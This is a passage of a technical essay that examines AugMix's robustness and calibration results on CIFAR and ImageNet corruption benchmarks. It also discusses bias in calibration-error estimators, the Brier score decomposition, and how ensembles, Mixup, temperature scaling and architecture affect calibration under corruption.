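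On CIFAR-100-C, the share exceeds half only if the reference score is above 24.1%. The AugMix paper doesn't report clean errors for CIFAR-100, but a later test gives an idea of their size. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained a somewhat different Wide ResNet with AugMix and got a clean error of 21.2%. With that as the reference, the share is 45% rather than 27%, so the claim probably fails here too, but by less.

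On ImageNet-C, AugMix closes far less than half of the gap under either reference. It also falls short of half on every individual type of corruption. The best case is contrast, where AugMix lowers the corruption error from the earlier best of 68 to 58, which is 15% of the distance to zero.

How much of the calibration gap AugMix closes depends mainly on which earlier method it is compared with. It closes 63% of the gap between standard training and zero, but only 25% of the gap between Mixup and zero. When AugMix is compared with the best earlier method for each network, the share ranges from 9% on DenseNet to 46% on the All Convolutional Network. These shares would be somewhat higher if a realistic best score replaced zero, because even a perfectly calibrated network scores above zero on average, as the next section explains. For the All Convolutional Network, the share would exceed half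 if that best score were above 0.7%.

AugMix also makes predictions more stable, which could be another of the cases the abstract refers to. CIFAR-10-P consists of short videos in which a picture changes gradually, and the score is the probability that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. AugMix averages 1.6%, compared with 3.6% for Mixup and 2.2% for adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. If the target is zero, AugMix closes 56% of the gap from Mixup but 27% of the gap from adversarial training. One good reason to prefer Mixup as the comparison is that adversarial training raises the clean error to 17.3%. But zero is a weak standard for this measure, because a classifier that gives every image the same label would reach it.

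### How the earlier score changes the result

The phrase "previous methods" is almost as ambiguous as "best possible performance". It is reasonable to exclude Random AutoAugment, because Hendrycks and colleagues built it themselves as a control. If it were included, AugMix would lower the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 17.0% to 11.2%. That would close less than half of the gap, whether measured to zero error (34%) or to the clean error of 4.9% (48%).

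The same method can also score differently in different papers. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 with standard training has an mCE of 80.6 in the AugMix experiments but 76.7 in those of Hendrycks and Dietterich, with the same clean error of 23.9%. Training on a mixture of ordinary and stylized images gives 73.3 in the first and 69.3 in the second. These differences of about 4 points are nearly as large as AugMix's 4.3-point lead over AutoAugment. Compared with the published 69.3, AugMix's 68.4 would close only about 1% of the gap to zero, although comparing scores from two training set-ups is not a fair way to rank methods.

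AugMix's score also varies. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives an mCE of 65.3 for the released ResNet-50, 3.1 points better than the published result. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues got 71.0 when they trained AugMix without the consistency loss. Anyone comparing a method with AugMix therefore needs to say which version they used.

The results on CIFAR-10-C hold up better. Siedel and colleagues measured an error of 25.4% for Mixup combined with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and 13.4% for AugMix. AugMix closes 47% of the gap to zero error and 56% of the gap to its clean error of 4.2%. Both shares are close to those in the original paper.

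A few of the original figures contradict one another:

- The introduction reports that AugMix reduces the error from 28.4% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 54.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The averages in the table of results are 29.0% to 12.5% and 55.6% to 38.3%.
- The introduction describes both reductions as roughly a halving, but the error on CIFAR-100-C falls by less than a third.
- For AugMix combined with stylized images, the text gives an mCE of 64.1 and the table gives 64.9. The 15 corruption errors in the table average 64.9, so the 64.1 is probably a slip.

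None of these changes which cases pass the half-way mark.

### Mixup is well calibrated only on corrupted images

Mixup makes a new training image by blending two others, and blends their labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog", so the network learns to be less than certain about many of its training images.

Among the earlier methods, Mixup has the lowest average calibration error on corrupted images but the highest on clean ones. The table gives the averages that Hendrycks and colleagues report for four networks.

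| Training | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10 | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

With Mixup, all four networks have lower calibration error on corrupted images than on clean ones, most likely because Mixup makes them underconfident. If a network with Mixup's average accuracy were 82% confident in every prediction, its confidence would be 12.8 points too low on clean images, where accuracy is 94.8%, but only 5.5 points too high on corrupted images, where accuracy is 76.5%. Its calibration would improve simply because its accuracy had fallen closer to its confidence.

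Mixup's low error on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that its confidence responds to damage. The 25% share is also harder to interpret, because the best earlier score on corrupted images comes from Mixup, which performs badly on clean images. AugMix is better than Mixup on both sets, and it closes 57% of the gap between zero and the CIFAR-10-C error of CutMix, the best earlier method on clean images.

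Other experiments suggest that Mixup's effect on calibration varies with the dataset. Amerehi and Healy found that it tended to raise calibration error on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. On clean ImageNet images, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues measured an RMS calibration error of 5.8% with Mixup, only slightly higher than the 5.6% with standard training. On ImageNet-C, Mixup's calibration error was still lower, at 7.3% compared with 12.0%. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the objects, it was 44.6%, compared with 19.7% for standard training.

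In the same experiments, AugMix without the consistency loss was less well calibrated than Mixup. Its RMS calibration error was 18.8% on CIFAR-100-C and 9.2% on ImageNet-C, compared with 13.0% and 7.3% for Mixup. Much of AugMix's good calibration in the original CIFAR-10-C result may come from the consistency loss, but these experiments also used different datasets and training schedules.

### Later augmentation methods

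*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) groups the mixing methods that followed AugMix by what they mix: artistic styles, spatial changes or the frequencies that make up an image. The errors below are for small Wide ResNets and come from the accuracies that Siedel and colleagues report.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean error | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100 clean error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
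| AugMix | 4.2% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 37.0% |
| IPMix | 4.0% | 8.6% | 19.4% | 28.6% |
| NoisyMix | 3.1% | 7.2% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| Stylized synthetic images | 3.0% | 6.5% | 16.9% | 25.1% |

NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with a form of Mixup that adds noise inside the network. The last row is Siedel and colleagues' own method. They add pictures from an image generator to the training set and repaint some of them in the style of random paintings, reasoning that this replaces unrealistic textures while keeping the shapes. They also use random erasing and added noise, but leave out the kinds of noise in the test. The figures do not isolate the effect of each method, because the last two networks trained for 600 epochs (passes through the training data) and IPMix used a deeper network.

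On CIFAR-10-C, corruption now adds only about 3.5 points to the best network's clean error, but on CIFAR-100-C it still adds about 8. The best network's 6.5% error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is no higher than the error of AugMix's All Convolutional Network on clean images.

PixMix blends training images with fractals and with computer-generated patterns that strongly activate parts of a neural network. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report that it has an RMS calibration error of 3.7% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 9.4% for AugMix without the consistency loss. This closes 61% of the gap to zero, a larger share than AugMix closed relative to Mixup. Classification error fell less, from 12.4% to 9.5%.

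Noise has remained a weak point for AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues added regular wave patterns of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images and found AugMix much more robust to the finer patterns than standard training. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* still identifies fine-grained noise as a difficulty and adds a second consistency loss, which compares clean images with copies containing different amounts of Gaussian noise. Combining this loss with earlier augmentation methods improved robustness by 3.7% and calibration by 5.5% across the common corruptions. These scores exclude Gaussian noise, because the network had trained on it, but include shot noise, which looks similar.

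On ImageNet-C, progress with ResNet-50 has been slower. PixMix reached an mCE of 65.8, slightly worse than the released AugMix model. A larger network can lower mCE about as much as AugMix did. The supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports an mCE of 80.6 for ResNet-50, 74.0 for ResNet-152 and 68.5 for ResNet-500. ResNet-50 with AugMix has almost the same mCE as ResNet-500, at 68.4.

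## Why a perfectly calibrated model does not score zero

Zero is too strict a reference score for AugMix's calibration results because the accuracy in each group of predictions varies by chance, and the usual formulas count this variation as miscalibration.

Guo and colleagues write that a perfectly calibrated model has equal accuracy and confidence in every group, or bin. That is true of a bin's expected accuracy but rarely of its accuracy on a real test set. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, 90 of them are right on average, but the standard deviation is 3, and exactly 90 are right only about 13% of the time. The deviations average to zero, but the ECE takes their absolute values and the RMS calibration error squares them, so a bin with 87 right and a bin with 93 right both add to the error instead of cancelling.

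### How large the effect is with bins of 100

Let $c_i$ be the confidence of prediction *i* in one of AugMix's bins, which hold 100 predictions of similar confidence, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference between the bin's accuracy and its mean confidence is the average of the 100 values $z_i - c_i$. Under perfect calibration, each of these has a mean of zero and a variance of $c_i(1-c_i)$. If the predictions are independent, the variances add up, so

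$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{acc} - \text{conf})^2\right] = \frac{1}{100^2}\sum_{i=1}^{100} c_i(1-c_i) \approx \frac{c(1-c)}{100}$$

where *c* is the typical confidence in the bin. At a confidence of 0.9 this is 0.0009, and its square root is 3.0%. A perfectly calibrated model that made every prediction at 90% would thus have an RMS calibration error of about 3.0%, and an ECE of about 2.4% on the same bins. At a confidence of 99% the RMS error would be 1.0%, and at 50% it would be 5.0%, the highest possible value.

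Real networks make predictions at many different confidences, but their accuracy alone is enough to set a limit. The expected squared error over the whole test set is the average of *c*(1 − *c*) divided by 100. Because *c*(1 − *c*) curves downwards, its average can't exceed its value at the average confidence, which for a perfectly calibrated model equals the accuracy *a*. Therefore

$$\text{expected RMS calibration error} \le \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{100}}$$

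The limit applies to the expected score, so the score on a single test set can exceed it slightly. With 10,000 images and a constant confidence, the score typically varies by about 7% of its value.

A larger test set doesn't lower this limit, because it adds bins of 100 without making any of them more precise. Larger bins do lower it. For a model with 93.5% accuracy, the limit is 2.5% with bins of 100 but 1.0% if 10,000 predictions go into 15 equally large bins.

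### Two AugMix results compared with the limit

The All Convolutional Network trained with AugMix has 93.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and an RMS calibration error of 2.2%. This error is below the 2.5% limit, so it is compatible with perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated network would score 2.2% if, for example, it made 80% of its predictions at 99% confidence and the rest at 71.5%.

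A score of 2.2% doesn't prove that the network is perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated network with the same accuracy would score only 1.7% if it made 90% of its predictions with 99.5% confidence and the rest with 39.5%. Whether chance alone explains the 2.2% depends on how the network's confidences are spread, which the AugMix paper doesn't report.

On CIFAR-10-C the same network has 85.0% accuracy and an RMS calibration error of 5.2%. The limit at this accuracy is 3.6%, so chance can't explain the whole error. Subtracting the squares (0.052² − 0.0357²) and taking the root leaves a real calibration error of at least about 3.8%.

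Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the predictions for all corruptions or scored each corruption separately and averaged the scores. The 3.6% limit holds either way, because the square root of *a*(1 − *a*) also curves downwards, so its average over corruptions with different accuracies can't exceed its value at the average accuracy.

Related code doesn't show how the AugMix experiments combined the corruptions. The pytorch-ood library includes a version of the calibration function that Hendrycks published with another project (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). The function scores one set of predictions and leaves any averaging over corruptions to the user. It also skips the bin with the highest confidence. On 10,000 images this omits only 1% of the predictions, but on a set of 100 to 199 images it omits the only bin and returns zero for every model. If the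 AugMix experiments used this function, the omission could only have lowered the 5.2%, so the network would still be miscalibrated.

AugMix closed 46% of the calibration gap on this network when the gap is measured from Mixup's 9.7% to zero. Under these limits, however, a perfectly calibrated network with 85.0% accuracy on ten classes would score between about 1.2% and 3.6%. It would score about 1.2% if it were certain of 83% of its predictions and made the rest at 10% confidence, the lowest possible with ten classes. Measuring the gap to these scores instead of zero raises the share closed to between 53% and 73%. For the average of all four networks, the share stays below half, because a larger share would require a reference score above 5.6%, and bins of 100 predictions allow at most 5.0%.

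### Large bins hide errors, small bins add noise

Larger bins reduce the effect of chance, but they can hide real miscalibration. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that the calibration error measured after averaging predictions within bins is never higher than the true error and may be lower. For any choice of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 49%. There, half of the predictions in each bin are too confident and half are not confident enough, so the bin's average prediction matches its average outcome.

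Kumar and colleagues also looked for calibration error hidden by wide bins in a network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated the network with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that converts each confidence into a new one, and then measured its calibration error on 25,000 other images. The error was about 2% with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They conclude that earlier work had understated calibration errors. However, smaller bins also raise an uncorrected estimate by chance, so the size of the increase measures hidden error only if the estimate corrects for this.

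*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* argues that any method based on bins has to trade precision against the ability to detect errors at particular confidences. It recommends adding up the differences between outcomes and predictions in order of confidence, which requires no bins.

### Measuring the bias by simulation

To find out how far an estimate is from the truth, researchers need a case in which they know the true calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, created such cases from the published outputs of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet:

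1. For each network, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence.
2. They calculated the true calibration error from the two curves.
3. They drew artificial test sets from the curves and applied each estimator to them.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the true error from the average estimate. The result is the estimator's bias.

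A simulation of a perfectly calibrated network kept realistic confidences but set the accuracy at each confidence equal to that confidence. The usual estimate of calibration error, which uses 15 bins of equal width, was still clearly above zero. For every estimator tested, the bias grew as the true calibration error shrank, so the estimates are least reliable for the best-calibrated models.

Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width. CIFAR networks make most of their predictions at very high confidence, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave few in the others, where accuracy varies widely. The difference was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out. AugMix uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, but each holds only 100, so chance still has a large effect. Roelofs and colleagues found that larger test sets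 support more bins, though the best number also depends on other factors.

Their estimator, ECE-sweep, chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with a few bins with equal numbers of predictions and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next most confident. They reason that a model's true accuracy should not fall as confidence rises, so a dip probably comes from noise.

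The bias can lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten networks: temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). Choosing by the usual estimate gave the truly best method for 3 of the 10 networks, and choosing by ECE-sweep gave it for 7. Both estimates led to the wrong method for both ImageNet networks. Ten networks are a small sample, and the "true" errors come from fitted curves that, like ECE-sweep, assume accuracy rises with confidence. This shared assumption may have favoured ECE-sweep.

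In another simulation, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 images. With fewer than 500 images, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. The clean CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 10,000 images. Real networks are often more confident, which reduces the noise, but AugMix's 2.2% could still include a real error too small to detect reliably.

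### Correcting the estimate

Kumar and colleagues recommend a debiased estimator from meteorology, which estimates how much chance adds in each bin and subtracts it. For squared differences, chance adds the variance of the bin's accuracy. With $n_b$ predictions in bin *b*, the estimate becomes

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

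Suppose a bin of 100 predictions has a mean confidence of 90% and 94 of them are correct. The squared difference is 0.0016, and subtracting the correction of 0.00057 leaves 0.00103. If exactly 90 are correct, the squared difference is zero and the result is −0.00091. Negative values are needed to offset the positive ones in other bins, so that the total for a perfectly calibrated model is zero on average.

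Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of images the corrected estimator needs for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins. With four times as many bins, it needs about twice as many images, while the uncorrected estimator needs about four times as many. But the correction can't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

The best estimator depends on how well calibrated the model is. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator with equally filled bins had less bias than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated models. For realistic, miscalibrated models, ECE-sweep's average absolute bias was about a third smaller than the debiased estimator's. A smoothing method without bins had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

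Several later estimators also avoid bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a function that predicts a model's accuracy from its confidence, and test it on predictions they did not use for fitting. For the confidence in the predicted class, their method works like this:

1. Divide the test predictions into several parts and set one aside.
2. Fit the function to the other parts. V-ECE starts with temperature scaling and refines it with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.
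3. For each prediction in the part set aside, use the function to judge whether the confidence is too high or too low. If too high, subtract the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the confidence. If too low, subtract the confidence from the outcome.
4. Average these differences, then repeat the procedure with each of the other parts set aside.

If a model is always 90% confident but right only 80% of the time, the function will rate its confidence as too high, and the differences will average about 10%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the function's ratings are unrelated to the held-out outcomes, and the differences average zero. Wrong ratings can only lower the expected result, so V-ECE never overstates the true calibration error on average. It is therefore better suited to proving that a model is miscalibrated than to certifying that it is calibrated.

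On test problems with known calibration errors, Berta and colleagues found V-ECE among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-outcome problems, such as whether the predicted class is right. For the full set of class probabilities, it was the most accurate of the five estimators tested.

### A calibrated model that can't recognize its own mistakes

Suppose the All Convolutional Network keeps its predicted classes but gives each one a confidence of 93.5%, its accuracy on clean images. It is then perfectly calibrated on those images, because 93.5% of its predictions are right. But it gives the same confidence to a clear picture of a ship and to a blurred shape it has mistaken for a frog, so a user can't tell which predictions to check.

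Its calibration score also depends on how its predictions are binned. With 15 bins of equal width, all predictions fall into one bin and the ECE is zero. With AugMix's bins of 100 predictions, the RMS calibration error is about 2.5%, higher than the real network's 2.2%.

The Brier score reveals the problem. For a prediction with confidence *c*, let *A* be the true accuracy at that confidence and *z* the outcome. The outcome has a mean of *A* and a variance of *A*(1 − *A*), so the expected squared difference between confidence and outcome is

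$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-z)^2\right] = (c-A)^2 + A(1-A)$$

Averaging over all predictions gives the Brier score for the predicted class:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c-A)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[A(1-A)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The refinement is lower for a model that separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. Berta and colleagues explain that a similar split exists for every proper scoring rule, including the NLL.

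In this invented example, three models classify the same 100 images, and each gets 80 right. The second and third models divide the images into the same two groups. They get 72 of 75 right (96%) in one group and 8 of 25 right (32%) in the other.

| Model | Confidence | RMS calibration error | Calibration part | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on all images | 0% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
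| Calibrated | 96% on 75 images, 32% on 25 | 0% | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Overconfident | 100% on 75 images, 60% on 25 | 14.4% | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.104 |

The overconfident model has the worst calibration but a much better Brier score than the constant one. It is also more useful for finding mistakes. A person who checks every prediction with a confidence below 70% will find 17 of its 20 mistakes by looking at 25 images. The constant model gives every prediction the same confidence, so with any threshold the person would check either all of the images or none.

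A constant confidence also stops being calibrated once corruption changes the accuracy. If the All Convolutional Network always reported 93.5% confidence, it would be 8.5 points too confident on CIFAR-10-C, where its accuracy is 85.0%. Chance variation within bins of 100 predictions would raise its RMS calibration error to about 9%.

The real network's 5.2% is lower because its confidence falls when images are corrupted. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS calibration error, so the network's average confidence must be at least 91.3% on clean images and at most 90.2% on corrupted ones.

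Lowering the constant confidence to 85.0% would restore calibration on the pooled corrupted images, but not on each corruption. If accuracy is 95% under one corruption and 75% under another, a constant 85% has no calibration error when researchers pool equal numbers of images from each, but an error of 10 percentage points on each when they score them separately. Papers should therefore state whether they pool corruptions or score them separately, even though the choice doesn't affect the limit for perfect calibration.

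### Why ECE is still worth reporting

The Brier score alone doesn't show how to improve a model. Berta and colleagues show that calibration error, measured with a proper scoring rule, is the part of the score that the best possible recalibration would remove. In the example above, recalibrating the overconfident model would lower its Brier score from 0.104 to 0.083. Recalibrating the constant model would not lower its score, because that model needs confidences that distinguish between images.

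ECE is also easier to interpret than a squared error because it is in percentage points, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities directly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns 1,000 patients a 10% probability of cancer. About 100 of them should have it. If 200 do, a hospital that planned treatment from the probabilities will have half the capacity it needs, however well the system ranks the patients by risk.

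An ECE is most informative when reported with the accuracy, the Brier score, the binning method and the ECE expected under perfect calibration. Researchers can estimate this expected ECE without collecting new images. They keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each prediction as right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and compute the ECE. The average over about 1,000 repetitions is the reference score for that model, test set and choice of bins.

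## How calibration changes as corruption grows

A network stays calibrated on corrupted images only if its confidence falls as far as its accuracy does. In most older networks, confidence falls too little, so they become more overconfident as the corruption gets worse. Some newer pretrained models are underconfident on clean images, and moderate corruption can improve their calibration. Averaging over severities, as the AugMix paper does, hides both patterns.

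### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven ways of producing probabilities. They used a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

- The baseline is the unmodified network.
- Temperature scaling uses a temperature fitted on clean validation images.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during prediction and averages 128 such predictions.
- An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights.
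- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over values drawn from these ranges. It was hard to get working on ImageNet, so the results cover only CIFAR-10.
- Two cheaper variants apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruptions became more severe. Each method was tested on 16 corruptions at five severities, or 80 corrupted test sets per dataset. The graphs have one box per method and severity, showing the middle half of the results across the 16 corruptions, with bars out to the best and worst. The tables pool all 80 test sets and list the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile.

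| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 (25th / median / 75th) | ECE, ImageNet (25th / median / 75th) | Median Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Median Brier score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8% | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4% | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0% | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9% | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4% | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9% | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0% | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3% | 0.299 | 0.667 |
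| SVI | 2.9 / 6.4 / 18.7% | – | 0.363 | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 / 13.6 / 29.2% | 3.4 / 7.1 / 12.3% | 0.416 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8 / 13.5 / 27.5% | 6.5 / 10.6 / 14.8% | 0.431 | 0.766 |

Which method is best calibrated depends on how badly the test images are corrupted. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the 25th percentile (2.2% versus 3.1%) but a much higher one at the 75th (18.0% versus 11.0%). A paper that tested only mild corruptions could therefore rank temperature scaling above the ensemble, even though the ensemble is better calibrated on badly corrupted images.

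On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduces the unmodified network's ECE by 46% at the 25th percentile, 29% at the median and 21% at the 75th percentile. The ensemble reduces it by between 61% and 69% at all three. These reductions are approximate because the median test set for one method may not be the median for another.

The ensemble's advantage looks smaller in the Brier score, where it lowers the ImageNet median by only 9%. A network would have to be always right and always certain to score zero, so most of the median score is not due to poor calibration. On ImageNet, dropout more than halves the median ECE but makes the median Brier score slightly worse.

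(The Brier scores in these tables must be on the scale from 0 to 2. The paper's formula divides by the number of classes, but with ten classes no score could then exceed 0.2.)

### Why a temperature fitted on clean images stops working

Temperature scaling corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the images used to fit the temperature. If corruption changes this gap, that temperature is wrong for the corrupted images.

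The network in the earlier example, with logits 4, 2 and 0, has a confidence of 66.5% at a temperature of 2, which is about right if 67% of the clean images show a cat. If fog shrinks the logits to 3, 1.5 and 0, the confidence at the same temperature drops to 59%. If only 45% of the predictions are still right, the network is now 14 points too confident, and its confidence would match its accuracy at a temperature of about 4.4. Heavier fog would need yet another temperature, which can't be found by fitting on clear photographs.

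A temperature fitted on clean images can still help on corrupted ones, as it did at every percentile in the table. The unmodified networks were overconfident, and the fitted temperature lowered their confidence, though not enough for corrupted images. But Ovadia and colleagues also found that temperature scaling can do harm. They trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced some of its input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE on the altered data from 9.7% to 11.3%.

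### Why ensembles are less confident

Averaging the probabilities of several networks can't raise their average confidence. If network *m* gives class *k* the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, then for *M* networks

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

The ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its networks only when the networks agree on a top class. If one network gives "cat" 90% and another gives "dog" 70% and "cat" 30%, their average confidence is 80%, but the ensemble predicts "cat" with 60% confidence.

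Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks usually raises accuracy, because the networks make partly different mistakes, and lowers confidence where they disagree. An ensemble of overconfident networks therefore tends to be better calibrated than its members. Corruption probably strengthens this effect by making the networks disagree more, which lowers the ensemble's confidence on damaged images without any fitting to those images.

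Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the benefit of ensembles came just from having more parameters. Networks with twice as many filters were neither better calibrated nor more accurate at medium and high severities. Most of the benefit came with the first five networks, although five networks still take about five times the computation and storage of one.

### How two remedies for overconfidence add up to underconfidence

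An ensemble lowers confidence whether or not its members are overconfident. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained ensembles with Mixup, whose blended labels already make each member less confident. Ensembling lowered confidence further while raising accuracy.

Suppose each member of an ensemble is right 80% of the time and has an average confidence of 78%. If the ensemble is right 84% of the time and its average confidence falls to 74%, the gap between accuracy and confidence grows from 2 points to 10.

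The table below has Wen and colleagues' results for ensembles of four separately trained Wide ResNets.

| Training of the members | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| CAMixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Mixup made the ensemble underconfident, as it does single networks. This raised the ensemble's clean ECE from 0.8% to 6.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.1% to 9.4% on CIFAR-100, but lowered its ECE on the corrupted images of both datasets. Mixup also raised accuracy throughout, for example from 76.8% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10-C. An evaluation on corrupted images alone would therefore show an improvement on every measure.

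Wen and colleagues' own correction, CAMixup, compares confidence with accuracy for each class on validation images after each pass through the training data, then applies Mixup only to the classes where the network is overconfident. These are mostly hard classes such as cats and dogs, and rarely easy ones such as cars and ships. CAMixup removes most of the damage on clean CIFAR-10 images but only about 60% of it on CIFAR-100.

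Wen and colleagues say that AugMix can be combined with ensembles without harming calibration, because it changes the images and leaves the labels alone. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but on CIFAR-100 the clean ECE of the AugMix ensemble is 5.1%, more than twice that of the standard ensemble. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so we can't tell from these figures whether underconfidence is the cause. With BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save compute and memory, AugMix barely changed the clean ECE on CIFAR-100 (3.0% compared with 2.8%).

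The conflict with Mixup is also much weaker on ImageNet, where adding it to BatchEnsemble raised the ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Augmentation doesn't have to conflict with ensembles. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) describes giving each member a different augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images, which improved calibration and accuracy on both clean and shifted data.

### Architecture, size and pretraining

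Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) asked whether newer designs behave the same way in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and released measurements for 180 models from 16 families. The families include BiT, a set of large residual networks, and two designs without the usual convolutions, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. ViT divides an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. MLP-Mixer is similar but simpler.

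Minderer and colleagues tested calibration on clean ImageNet images, ImageNet-C and three collections of naturally different images. They set aside 20% of the clean validation images to fit a temperature, and left the corrupted versions of those images out of the tests. They reported ECE before and after temperature scaling so that readers could separate general overconfidence or underconfidence from other calibration errors.

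ViT and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and best-calibrated models on clean images. On ImageNet-C, their calibration also worsened more slowly than that of the other model families, with or without temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues tested three possible causes.

Within most model families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on clean images but much lower error. The largest ViT misclassified 11.8% of clean images with an ECE of 1.7%, while a small one misclassified 19.4% with an ECE of 1.0%. At high corruption severities, the larger models were better calibrated in most families. The calibration trend on clean images is less certain, because its direction among BiT models depends on the number of bins used to compute ECE.

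More pretraining images made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, a small BiT model had an ECE of 1.85% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Pretraining for longer lowered the clean error of a larger BiT model from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major factor in the differences between families, because neither size nor pretraining explained them. The families also differ in other details of training, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the architecture.

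Minderer and colleagues compared different networks and found that more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated on corrupted images, and that the families that did best on clean images generally stayed best. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean images usually didn't carry over to corrupted ones, but they compared ways of producing probabilities with the same kind of network. A better network may lose less of the information in a damaged image, which fitting a temperature can't achieve because it leaves the network itself unchanged.

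Minderer and colleagues also weighed accuracy against calibration for a user who can reject uncertain predictions, such as a doctor who reviews those images personally. They compared a large BiT model with a small one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower but whose error was 8 points higher. The large model had the lower total penalty as long as the user rejected no more than about 70% of predictions. A small improvement in ECE is therefore a poor reason to choose a much less accurate model.

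### Models that are underconfident on clean images

EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was an exception in the 2021 comparison. It was underconfident on clean images, and its ECE fell as corruption increased. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the cause was label smoothing, which shifts a little probability in the training labels from the right class to the others. To test this, they trained copies of another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. The best amount differed at each severity, but after they fitted temperatures on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. They concluded that label smoothing tunes a model to one level of corruption and doesn't improve its calibration in general.

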